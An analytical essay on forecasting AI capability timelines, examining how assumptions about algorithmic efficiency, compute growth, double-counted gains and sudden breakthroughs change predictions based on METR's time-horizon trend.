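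A forecast that uses a single rate of algorithmic progress leaves out the uncertainty about that rate. Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who criticised Cotra for using one fixed value each for price trends and efficiency instead of distributions that could change over time, and thought this made her too confident. Her model gave less than a 10% chance of timelines as short as today's median, and a range of efficiency rates would probably have raised that chance.

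A forecaster can also mistakenly apply an accurate rate of catch-up progress to the frontier. Using MIRI's catch-up estimate of 60× a year, for example, they would predict that crossing the six orders of magnitude takes 2.4 years, instead of 5.1 years at 3× a year.

The growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, provides a check, because it follows the best models. In the equation that Whitfill and colleagues use, the horizon grows at a rate equal to the combined growth of compute and efficiency, multiplied by a slope of about 0.45. With compute growing 5× a year, that implies:

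| Efficiency growth at the frontier | Task length doubles every |
|---|---|
| 3× a year | 6.8 months |
| 10× a year | 4.7 months |
| 60× a year | 3.2 months |

The horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which fits 3× a year and is far from 60×. Whitfill's team made a similar calculation using compute estimates for the models METR had tested, and got about 3.5× a year. A horizon that doubled every four months would imply about 20× a year, unless training compute were growing faster than 5× a year. Reasoning models may well also have a different slope.

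### Counting the same gain twice

The same equation shows how easily a forecaster can count efficiency twice. The best models have used more compute and better methods every year, so the trend in task length already includes both. A forecaster might extend the seven-month doubling trend and then speed it up because "algorithms are also improving 3× a year", so that the horizon doubles about every five months. The forecast time to get from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month of 167 hours would then fall from 4.3 years to three, only because the forecaster counted algorithmic progress twice.

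Counting an efficiency gain twice is harder to notice when the gain is credited to a specific method. Suppose a laboratory releases a model in 2026 and announces that a new method made its training ten times as efficient. If the forecaster's trend line already includes that model's score, it already includes the method's effect. Adding another tenfold gain would be right only if the method still had unused potential, for example because the laboratory had so far applied it only to a small model.

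A fair way to test a forecast is to work out how it would change if efficiency stopped improving tomorrow. If the forecast combines separate estimates of compute and efficiency, the forecaster can set the efficiency term to zero. A forecaster who extends a trend in benchmark scores has to flatten the trend itself. If they only remove an adjustment added to that trend, the forecast still assumes that methods will improve as they did before.

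Alexander points to a change in the time-horizon trend around 2024, when models began to do more computation while answering. A forecast based only on the trend since 2024 already includes the effect of reasoning training, so adding that effect separately would count it twice.

### When chips slow down, methods may slow down too

A forecast that assumes a fixed rate of algorithmic progress may underestimate the effect of a chip shortage, because it slows the growth of compute but not of efficiency. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model*, for example, combines separate projections for algorithmic progress, investment and hardware. A user who lowers investment to represent a shortage would also have to lower algorithmic progress, if fewer chips mean fewer experiments.

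Compute and algorithmic efficiency rose together, so the historical data can't show whether efficiency would have kept improving without more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that the growth in compute may explain much of the measured progress. A rate measured in those years might not hold if compute grows much more slowly.

Whitfill and colleagues, whose model makes better methods depend on compute for experiments, worked out how much this could matter. They estimated OpenAI's research compute from 2018 to 2025, using its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. This included training and experiments but not the computing OpenAI used to serve customers. Research compute and time horizon had both grown at nearly constant rates. In their model, this means that the two growth rates are proportional:

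future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. In this scenario, which they call mainly illustrative, OpenAI's compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028 and grows more slowly afterwards.

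Month-long tasks are delayed by seven years at 80% reliability and by four at 50%, because AI agents are further from doing such tasks at the higher reliability, so more of the remaining progress falls in the slow years. The team also tried a version in which each further increase in compute improves the horizon by less. In that version, week-long tasks arrive seven years late, compared with two in the main version. If returns do diminish, the main results understate the delay.

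It is uncertain how far compute growth will fall. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP will probably be possible by 2030, with electricity as the first constraint. That is 400 times the largest run on public record, from 2025, so even reaching this size would mean growth of a little over 3× a year. *Slowdown After 2028* gives a more pessimistic projection, in which training compute grows three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. That would reduce a trend of 5× a year to about 1.5× to 1.7×.

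### A case in which compute growth halves

Suppose training compute grows 5× a year and efficiency 3×. Compute growth then slows to about 2.2× a year, which is half as many orders of magnitude per year. Efficiency growth either stays at 3× or slows in the same way, to about 1.7×. When the slowdown begins, the capability in question requires six more orders of magnitude of effective compute. These figures are illustrative and calculated from the formulas above.

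| | No slowdown | Compute growth halves, efficiency growth holds | Both halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute grows | 15× a year | 6.7× a year | 3.9× a year |
| Task length doubles every | 6.8 months | 9.6 months | 13.5 months |
| The capability arrives after | 5.1 years | 7.3 years | 10.2 years |
| A surprise tenfold gain saves | 10 months | 15 months | 20 months |

A forecaster who assumes a fixed rate of algorithmic progress would expect a delay of 2.2 years. If that progress depends entirely on compute, the true delay is 5.1 years.

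The truth is probably between the last two columns. In the rough version of Whitfill's model that includes OpenAI's staff, with headcount growing 1.6× a year, halving compute growth from 5× cuts efficiency growth by a little under a third, and the capability arrives after about nine years. That assumes the company keeps hiring at the same pace, but it might also stop hiring if it can't afford more chips.

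If automated researchers can replace many experiments with extra thought, efficiency gains could depend less on chips, and Whitfill's forecast would no longer apply. For related reasons, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* advises against extending the time-horizon trend much past tasks that take one working month. By the time AI can do such tasks, automated research could be speeding up progress, while limits on compute around 2030 could be slowing it down.

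Capabilities improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in the largest training runs. This is weak evidence against Whitfill's model, in which efficiency gains need more compute, because OpenAI's research budget nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. Its researchers could probably run many more experiments even if its final training runs stayed the same size.

### How one large jump would break the forecast

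These calculations all assume that efficiency rises smoothly. An algorithm-triggered overhang would break that assumption, because one discovery would bring years of progress at once on existing chips. In 2020, Cotra distinguished steady improvement from a "breakthrough" that makes an impossibly expensive model affordable. Yudkowsky objected to her method partly because he expected a paradigm shift that no rate of algorithmic progress could represent. Alexander replied that no such shift had happened by 2026, and that progress had mostly followed measurable trends.

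Forecasters can't represent a rare jump by adding its average effect to the yearly rate. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of discovering a method that makes training 1,000 times as efficient. On average this adds 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, which brings the capability's arrival in the no-slowdown case forward from 5.1 years to 4.5. The adjusted forecast gives no chance of the capability arriving within three years. But there is a 14% chance that someone finds the method within three years, in which case the capability would arrive by then. In most other cases, the adjusted forecast would be too early. A better forecast keeps the smooth rate and adds a separate probability for the jump.

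A scale-up overhang would show up in the compute term instead. If a company moved most of its chips into one training run, the largest run could grow tenfold in a few months and then stay the same size for years. A forecaster who extrapolated from those months would greatly overestimate the following year's growth.

### What to look for in 2027

The size of the largest training run would help most, if developers disclosed it. If the 2025 record of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP grew 5× a year, the largest run in mid-2027 would use more than 10^28 FLOP. If it grew about 2.2× a year, which is half as fast in orders of magnitude, that run would use about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

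To measure frontier efficiency separately from compute, one could compare the best new model trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP with the best 2025 model trained with the same amount. If frontier efficiency improves 3× a year, two years of better methods equal a ninefold increase in compute. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built from benchmark scores, that is about two thirds of the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. At 10× a year, the gain would be about 1.4 times that step. If small developers keep matching older models with far less compute, but the best model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP barely improves, then the fast published rates mostly describe catch-up progress.

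It will be hard to tell from task length alone whether efficiency depends on compute. In the worked case, the horizon grows 2.4-fold in a year if efficiency growth holds and 1.9-fold if it halves, a difference that measurement uncertainty could easily hide. OpenAI's projected slowdown also doesn't begin until about 2028. Comparing laboratories could answer the question sooner. If efficiency improves just as fast at companies whose research compute has stopped growing as at those whose compute is still multiplying, Whitfill's model is probably wrong. The comparison would have to exclude companies that distil other developers' models, since they benefit from experiments that others ran.

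To provide evidence of a jump, a laboratory would have to show a gain of 100× or more from one new method, without distillation and at close to frontier scale, on tasks as different as mathematics and managing a long software project. A forecaster who saw that should stop extrapolating the old rate and find out how much more the method gains from each further increase in compute.
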